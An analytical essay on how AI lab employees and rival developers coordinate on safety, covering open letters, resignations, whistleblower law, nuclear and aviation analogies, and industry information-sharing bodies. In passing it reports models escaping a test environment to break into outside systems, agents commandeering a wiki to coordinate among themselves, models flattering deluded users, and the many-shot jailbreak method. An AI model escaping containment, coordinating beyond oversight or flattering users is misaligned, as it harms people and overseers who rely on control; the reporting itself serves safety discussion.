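Suppose ten engineers at Alder all want the company to finish its tests, but they differ in how many colleagues must sign a public letter before they will. One will sign alone, the next needs one earlier signature, the next needs two, and so on up to an engineer who needs nine. Each signature prompts the next until all ten have signed. But if the second engineer is slightly more nervous and waits for two signatures, the letter stops at one name. The group's opinions have barely changed, yet managers see one complainer and nine people who seem content. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978.

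An organiser can still get the letter signed by collecting names privately and promising to publish only when there are six. The six least nervous engineers each need at most five others to sign, so all six can sign safely. Once the letter is published, the engineer who was waiting for six names adds a seventh, and then the last three sign too.

An anonymous survey could also tell Alder's engineers that their colleagues are worried. A public letter makes that worry common knowledge, because its readers, including Alder's managers and Birch's engineers, know that the others have read it too. This gives Birch's staff some reason to expect restraint from Alder.

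### Demands that an employer could grant

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Around a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had separately refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts. Google let the Maven contract expire and published a set of principles. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that in them Google said it would not develop technologies designed to cause harm.

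The signers were only about 5% of the workforce, but they wanted something their employer could grant, and the contract was small compared with the rest of Google's business. Their success didn't last. Palantir, a defence software company, took on work for Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024, it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

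OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave together, and OpenAI would have been nearly empty without them. Altman was back within five days. But the employees weren't asking for restraint. They defeated a board that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and a collapse would have ended a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

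In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed the next large letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the same pressure. They accused the government of making each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In game theory terms, the signers were trying to raise p, each side's confidence in the other.

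TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained limits on both uses. Staff at each company had learned from the letter what staff at the other thought. But executives negotiate the contracts, and neither company gained much assurance from the letter about the other's executives.

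### *Pacing the Frontier*

Executives were among the signers of the letter of 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", without asking anyone to slow down. The letter explains that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together.

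SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run a rival company. By the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

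Support for the letter varied by company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a comparison of the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. These shares understate support among researchers, since the totals include people in sales, law and other departments, and many of the best-known scientists signed. But SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was missing from the signatures. An absence like this can matter more than another hundred names from Anthropic, because a cautious company has to worry most about its least cautious rival.

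Mowshowitz thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signers. "Pace" is milder than "pause", and people could sign without accepting any particular estimate of the danger. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be fatal unless developers stop. He thought the letter was progress but too soft, and complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signers meant human extinction.

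The mild wording also limited what signers learned about each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but opposed any permanent stop and promised to resist endless bureaucratic hurdles. An engineer who read the letter could be confident that hundreds of people at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down, but not that any of them would support using it next year or would refuse to work on a model that broke an agreed limit.

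### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signers, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post on X that had more than 100 million views within days.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected the pressure to lead to skipped steps. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped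 to justify pushing ahead.

If Coxon is right about Anthropic, a company can have much of the culture that the Asilomar participants hoped for and still race. In Coxon's account, people at Anthropic agree about the danger and discuss it openly, but they lack confidence in everyone else and can't create that confidence among themselves.

Several colleagues supported Coxon in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".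 Coxon had urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", and these three at least confirmed the problems he described.

Earlier resignations with similar warnings reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's audience with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger over data centres had made people more receptive. People tend to find a claim more believable the more often they hear it, even if the evidence has not improved, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. He could not have planned on an audience that large, and an employee thinking of resigning today should probably expect one closer to Sharma's.

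Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. Within days, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, treat those calls as another cause of the surge in public attention, so it is hard to separate Coxon's influence from theirs.

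### What signing and leaving cost

People can sign a letter without giving up much. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Time reported. Their companies carried on building more capable models. Many employees also risked little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed it. A letter that management welcomes also does nothing to penalize a company for a careless release.

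What an employee gives up by acting affects how much an outsider can learn from the action. Suppose that 90% of worried employees and 45% of unworried ones would sign a letter that pleases their boss. A signature then only doubles the odds that the signer is worried. If 4% of worried employees but only 0.1% of unworried ones would resign over safety and give up a large shareholding, such a resignation multiplies the odds by 40. These figures are invented, but they show why one resignation can be more convincing than many signatures.

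There is some evidence that signing the July letter carried risks for some employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, includes 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names from a statement that their companies' leaders supported. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed by name, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signer he knew was sincere. This is useful evidence against the charge that the letter was marketing, though his acquaintances may not be typical.

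Employees who own shares in their company may be suspected of staying quiet to protect their wealth, or of exaggerating the power of AI to raise the shares' value. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings, reportedly at more than $1 trillion each. Coxon had an unusually good answer to both suspicions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, or become his to keep. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a stake in the industry. Axios presumed that researchers who had resigned over safety from other companies, particularly Google, left after their stock vested.

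Owning shares may also influence what employees ask for. If Alder slows down alone, Birch takes the market and Alder's shares fall, but the shares may lose much less if a common rule slows both companies. An employee who is worried but also wants to stay rich therefore has reason to prefer asking government for a common rule over demanding that Alder slow down alone. This motive doesn't make the request wrong, since joint restraint is also much safer than restraint by one company, but it does make signatures weak evidence of what staff would give up if the request failed.

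### Whether companies can simply replace them

When one researcher resigns, a frontier developer can usually hire another, who may care less about safety. Researchers who resign can also start a competitor. 10News notes that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic after citing concerns about how OpenAI was governed. Five years later, Coxon described Anthropic as locked in the same race.

Researchers' bargaining power may also be temporary. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and the leading companies want AI to take over research too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee in September that he saw about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. If it does, a threat to stop work will have much less effect than it did in 2023. Employees who want to secure lasting rules therefore have reason to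 push for them early.

Employees who leave have achieved more by speaking out than by withdrawing their labour. Kokotajlo said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council in October. A company can replace the work of people who leave, but it can't easily discredit what they know about the company. Their knowledge goes out of date, though, while current employees have newer information and can still object to a particular release.

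A group that refuses one task, as Google's nine engineers did, avoids some of these problems. Its members stay, so the share of cautious people in the company doesn't fall, and the company can't quickly replace several specialists at once. None of the 2026 letters organised such a refusal. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a joint staff pledge, which would come closer. If the pledge took effect only once enough people at each company had signed, it would work like the letter with a minimum of six names, and nobody would have to risk their job alone.

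### Asking government to act

*Pacing the Frontier* asks nothing of the signers' employers. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in the campaign to reinstate Altman, whereas this one tried to change the policy of a government unwilling to share control of a key military technology. The reader compared the signers to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little political influence when they opposed them.

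McCoy replied that the letter asked government for something "not possible for the labs to do on their own". Models of AI races mostly support this. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone removes only about a quarter of the risk that a common rule would remove, so a letter that persuaded only Anthropic to slow down might have achieved little. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that credible public signals give them cover to act. A week later, for example, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the letter in his *STATEMENT* (2026) calling for mandatory rules on AI. In the autumn, the Treasury answered that China would not pause, so the letter had won over some legislators but not the administration.

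Still, the signers could have asked for both. Companies don't need the government's help to fund safety work properly, publish their test results or protect employees who raise concerns. Management would also have had to give something up to accept such a demand, and rivals would have learned more from its answer than they did from an endorsement.

### How the law protects people who speak out

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about protecting employees who raise concerns. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it that June, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the policy after the report.

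The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Its signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers in AI come from legal conduct. For example, an engineer may be protected for reporting that Alder falsified a legally required safety record, but may have no protection for reporting that it skipped three months of voluntary tests.

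California narrowed this gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made a report on their response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer like Coxon, who worked on training, might not qualify, and contractors don't. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem, but not posts on X or conversations with journalists.

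Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. As Nolan points out, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks, possibly including existential ones, to investors when they go public. An employee who knew that such a disclosure was false would then have a clearer right to report it. A bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025 would also protect people who report AI dangers generally. The European Union's rules, unlike California's, cover contractors and, under some conditions, people who make their concerns public.

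Even a good law leaves employees unsure what will happen to them, because an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the July security incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of violations but gave no specifics, and did not connect the firings to METR.

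The three disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's complaint was that she had opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, said that she had received access to the account for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove that access, and had reported opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. The three denied leaking to the press and said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

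Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and a company that let staff share anything with anyone could not safely admit an outside evaluator. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, they could discourage other employees, because staff who don't know which conduct was forbidden may avoid outside evaluators altogether. SB 53 would not reassure them, since METR is not among the recipients it lists. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would place little burden on the company, and researchers at rival companies could also learn from them what their counterparts at OpenAI were free to discuss with them.

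## How competitors share safety knowledge

Frontier developers build their models in similar ways, so a fault one company finds may well be in its rivals' models too. If the company keeps quiet, the others may learn of the fault only when it does harm. The nuclear and airline industries each set up an institution to share such knowledge after accidents that others in the industry could have warned about.

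In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began losing cooling water. The operators misread their instruments but found the fault after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could have much worse results next time, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When a valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made the same mistake and about half the core melted.

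In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance to land, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

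American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people, some of whom work for other utilities, to each plant for two weeks. The team watches the operators, looks at maintenance and questions managers. It judges the plant against the best practice in the industry rather than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

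INPO does not publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to be frank with the inspectors. But once a year its president showed each company's grades to a meeting of all the chief executives. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that executives were deeply embarrassed to have their peers see poor grades.

Poor grades also raise a plant's insurance costs, because the utilities' joint insurance company charges more for plants with worse grades. It insures only INPO members. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor in the country must help pay. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, so one operator's carelessness is a financial risk to all the others.

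The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs INPO and can shut a plant down, which INPO can't do. INPO's experience with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that it needs a regulator with that power. It criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC closed Peach Bottom after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

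American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO's contribution to these improvements is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators bought better equipment and trained on simulators. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. INPO's inspectors can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years the damage took to develop.

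### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and pilots, started a scheme for reporting safety problems. Pilots had a reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or notices a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts call the reporter if they need more detail, then remove everything that could identify the person. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, and add the anonymous reports to a database that anyone can search.

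In return, the FAA does not fine or suspend people who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, although it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, aircraft accidents or deliberate breaches, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA's aviation reporting system has received about two million reports, which is good evidence that people in aviation trust it but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reported near-collisions could mean either more near-collisions or more pilots willing to report them. Flying has also become safer for other reasons, including better engines and devices that warn crews about high ground. The system's clearest successes are cases where someone fixed a specific hazard after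 a report.

### What changes when the members compete

For INPO's first two decades, most American utilities were monopolies in their own territories, and state regulators set their prices. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Pennsylvania how it maintained its valves. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a developer that helps a rival can lose business.

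Suppose Alder finds a trick that makes its model ignore its safety rules, and the same trick works on Birch's model. Alder gains 2 points by warning Birch, because a scandal at Birch would make the public distrust both companies. It also loses half a point, because some of Birch's customers would have switched to Alder after the scandal. Alder therefore comes out 1.5 points ahead, even if Birch never returns the favour.

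Suppose that Alder discovers a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. Sharing it is again worth 2 points in avoided scandal, but Alder loses 6 points in customers because Birch's product improves. Alder will share the method only if it expects Birch to send back discoveries worth more than 4 points. The nuclear monopolies could share almost anything they knew at close to zero commercial cost, and the law on accident costs raised the benefit of helping one another.

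Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited airlines, which also compete with each other, as a precedent for cooperation between AI companies. The comparison works for some kinds of knowledge. A pilot's account of a badly lit runway doesn't help another airline sell tickets, just as a warning about a trick does little for Birch's sales. But the airline reporting system depends on individuals who get something in return for their honesty, and airlines don't have to give up anything that makes their service more attractive.

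From the late 1990s, about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed to companies that sold electricity on the open market. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated as a result and had improved on some measures. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to set up a safety institution before competition intensifies. However, a reactor can sell nearly all the power it produces regardless of what its competitors do, and a safe reactor has fewer costly shutdowns. An AI company has less reason to expect that careful testing will pay for itself.

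The chemical industry is a less encouraging example. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. It had no outside inspectors at first and no penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had cut their pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. Poor performers could apparently use membership to look responsible. A safety program run by competitors may therefore be worse than having none if companies can join without changing how they operate.

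### Two clubs for AI companies

AI companies have formed several safety partnerships, which differ widely in what members share and with whom. None is known to punish members for withholding information.

| Arrangement | What members share | Who receives it | If a member withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | General good practice | Mostly the public | It keeps its seat |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six companies | No known penalty |
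| OpenAI–Anthropic tests (2025) | Access to models, then test results | Each other, then the public | The other can end the exercise |
| Planned standards authority (2026) | Standards for tests, audits and incident reports | Undecided | Undecided |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple and OpenAI soon joined, as did universities and campaign groups. The partnership publishes guidance on subjects such as releasing powerful models, and in 2020 it helped launch a public database of AI incidents. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it contains harms that are already publicly known. NASA's aviation safety database is more useful for prevention because much of it describes near misses.

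With such a varied membership, companies were never likely to reveal their secrets in the partnership. It could still have changed how they behaved, but Access Now, a digital rights group that resigned from it in 2020, said it had found no sign that the partnership had influenced the companies' attitudes.

The Frontier Model Forum is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It took until March 2025 for the members to sign an agreement on exchanging confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

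- **Flaws in models,** such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules
- **Threats,** such as a group that is trying to break into developers' systems
- **Capabilities of concern,** such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to act without human control.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried the idea by helping Anthropic alert researchers at other companies to several jailbreaks. One of these, many-shot jailbreaking, fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, which makes a model much more likely to answer a real one. The technique worked on several companies' models. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing it in 2024 and said it wanted to encourage a culture of sharing such discoveries.

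The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. All concern safety or security, such as improving defences, designing tests and preparing for incidents. This limit protects a company that shares a file of jailbreaks. But a company that reports that its unreleased model can break into computer networks by itself also reveals how advanced it is, and a limit on use can't undo that disclosure.

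The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and have used them to make their models safer. It also reports that members have produced shared test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But the Forum gives no figures and no example of a warning that helped a member avoid a danger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the exchange works. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

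Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. INPO was also secretive, but its members could see one another's grades. The Forum has not said that it compares its members or tells them who has contributed nothing. Without such a comparison, a member could receive the others' warnings without sharing its own.

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. Other developers running similar agents could have used an early warning. OpenAI may have given them one through the Forum, but outsiders can't check.

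### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with things like making drugs or planning attacks. Except for o3, every model from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with users, even those whose beliefs seemed delusional.

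OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

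Companies tend to look for the faults they already worry about, so a rival's tests can reveal faults they would miss. A developer is also unlikely to have trained its model, even by accident, to pass tests it has never seen. Anthropic praised OpenAI's o3 despite having nothing to gain commercially, which gives some reason to believe the rest of Anthropic's results.

The exercise was less demanding for the companies than it might seem. The models were already on sale, so bad results could embarrass a developer but couldn't delay a release. Neither company saw the other's unreleased models or learned whether it had cut corners while building them. In the earlier example, this is like Alder testing a product that Birch already sells, when Alder most needs to know whether Birch will test its next one.

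At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, complaining that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. To their credit, the companies kept their commercial rivalry separate from safety testing. But the access was voluntary, so either company could easily withdraw.

### A standards body planned by three rivals

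On 15 September 2026, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that talks had begun before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. Sam Altman had also hinted at a joint plan, but Oreskovic (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that it was unclear how anyone would monitor the companies taking part.

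The idea came from Demis Hassabis. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he proposed in July that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers.

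By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, the authority would support outside testing before release, decide how developers should report incidents and carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would also test models itself. Some of them thought the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had too few resources for the job.

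This would go well beyond the Forum's exchange of warnings. If Alder and Birch had to report the same kinds of incident and pass the same tests under auditors they both accepted, each would know much more about the other's conduct. INPO's inspectors did something similar for the utilities.

But the companies have copied only part of FINRA. By law, nearly every American firm that sells shares or bonds to the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies had not explained what powers the new authority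 would have over a developer that broke its rules.

Without legal backing, the authority would need another way to make membership matter. Insurers could require membership, as the utilities' insurer does, or large customers could refuse to buy models that hadn't passed the authority's tests. Otherwise the authority could resemble Responsible Care, and companies might join mainly for the good publicity. In the reports that 李 summarises, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem.

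### Knowledge that also improves the product

Developers lose little by sharing most of the kinds of information covered by the Forum's agreement. All of them want to keep out thieves and to stop people using their models to make weapons, and a warning about either does little to improve a competitor's product. In one case, sharing also serves the companies' commercial interests. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post about choosing AI suppliers, cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. Copying is partly a safety problem because it can strip out a model's safeguards, but it also reduces all three companies' sales, so they would have had reason to cooperate against it even if it posed no safety risk.

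Test methods are also fairly easy to share, and a common test lets companies compare results. But a test becomes less useful as more people see it. If Birch's engineers know which questions Alder uses, they may train their model to answer those questions well without making it any safer. Developers can share the design of a test and some examples while keeping the rest private, or leave the secret questions to an independent evaluator.

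Information about incidents is harder to share. Learning about a near miss at Alder could help Birch avoid an accident, but reporting it may embarrass Alder, expose it to lawsuits or reveal an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear punishment or commercial loss, and that telling other companies about a problem should not automatically create a duty to report it to the government. It proposes that companies share minor incidents and early warning signs voluntarily, and formally report serious incidents.

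Aviation supports part of this argument, since pilots report more freely to NASA than they would to the FAA. But NASA is independent of the airlines and publishes what it learns, whereas the Forum belongs to the companies and keeps their exchanges private. The FAA's protection also doesn't cover accidents or deliberate breaches. For similar exclusions in AI, someone other than the companies would have to decide which incidents to exclude, because each company has an interest in calling its own incidents minor.

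The most valuable safety research is often the hardest to share, because the same discovery can make a model both safer and more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, published a method of training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They did this partly to make AI systems do what people want. The Asilomar principles had called for this sort of cooperation between rivals. Developers later used the method to turn language models that only continued a text into helpful assistants, and it contributed a great deal to the success of ChatGPT.

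A company that made a comparable discovery today would have billions of dollars at stake. If it kept the method secret, its rivals couldn't use it to make their models safer. The rule that recipients may use information only for safety can't solve this, because training a more obedient model is both safety work and product development.

To avoid part of the difficulty, Felstead suggests that companies share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers that can't afford extensive tests, or build models together only for safety research. With such models, they could study a danger jointly without explaining how they train their best products. Private channels may also help with research that companies hesitate to publish because of how it might look. The commenter who complained about the secrecy of the Forum's agreement thought that managers might approve sending such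 work to other developers, even if they wouldn't release it to the public. Companies would still have to worry about helping a competitor.

### Whether joint work creates trust

The utilities joined INPO because each knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and ruin them all, which is why Rees called them hostages. Trust wasn't their reason for joining, but the inspections gave them evidence about one another year after year, and any trust they developed could be based on that evidence.

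The Frontier Model Forum also began with a limited common interest, and its lawyers had to do preparatory work before members would exchange much. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that companies still needed clearer guidance on what competition and export law allowed them to share (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). These precautions suggest that members share because the Forum has reduced the risk, rather than because they now trust one another in general.

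Felstead expects more from direct cooperation. If companies depend on one another's safety work, each benefits from the others' high standards, and hostility between them should fall. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races, lower hostility makes teams more careful. People who have spent weeks working with a rival to examine its models may also find it harder to believe that everyone there is reckless.

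The little evidence available is less encouraging. A year after OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Jacob Coxon reported that people at Anthropic used their distrust of OpenAI to justify pushing ahead. Relations might have been worse without the exercise, but a few weeks of joint testing by safety researchers evidently didn't end distrust in the rest of the company. The companies that cooperate most already had people in common and similar worries, so their good relations may have led to their joint work rather than resulted from it.

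Being reliable in one way also doesn't guarantee that a developer will be reliable in another. If Birch has warned Alder about ten jailbreaks, Alder can reasonably expect an eleventh warning. But Alder has learned much less about whether Birch would give up three months of sales to finish its tests, because sending warnings never required a sacrifice that large. Alder would learn more from joint work that sometimes required Birch to accept a loss, for example by reporting an embarrassing incident before anyone else found out or by delaying a release after Alder's testers found a fault.

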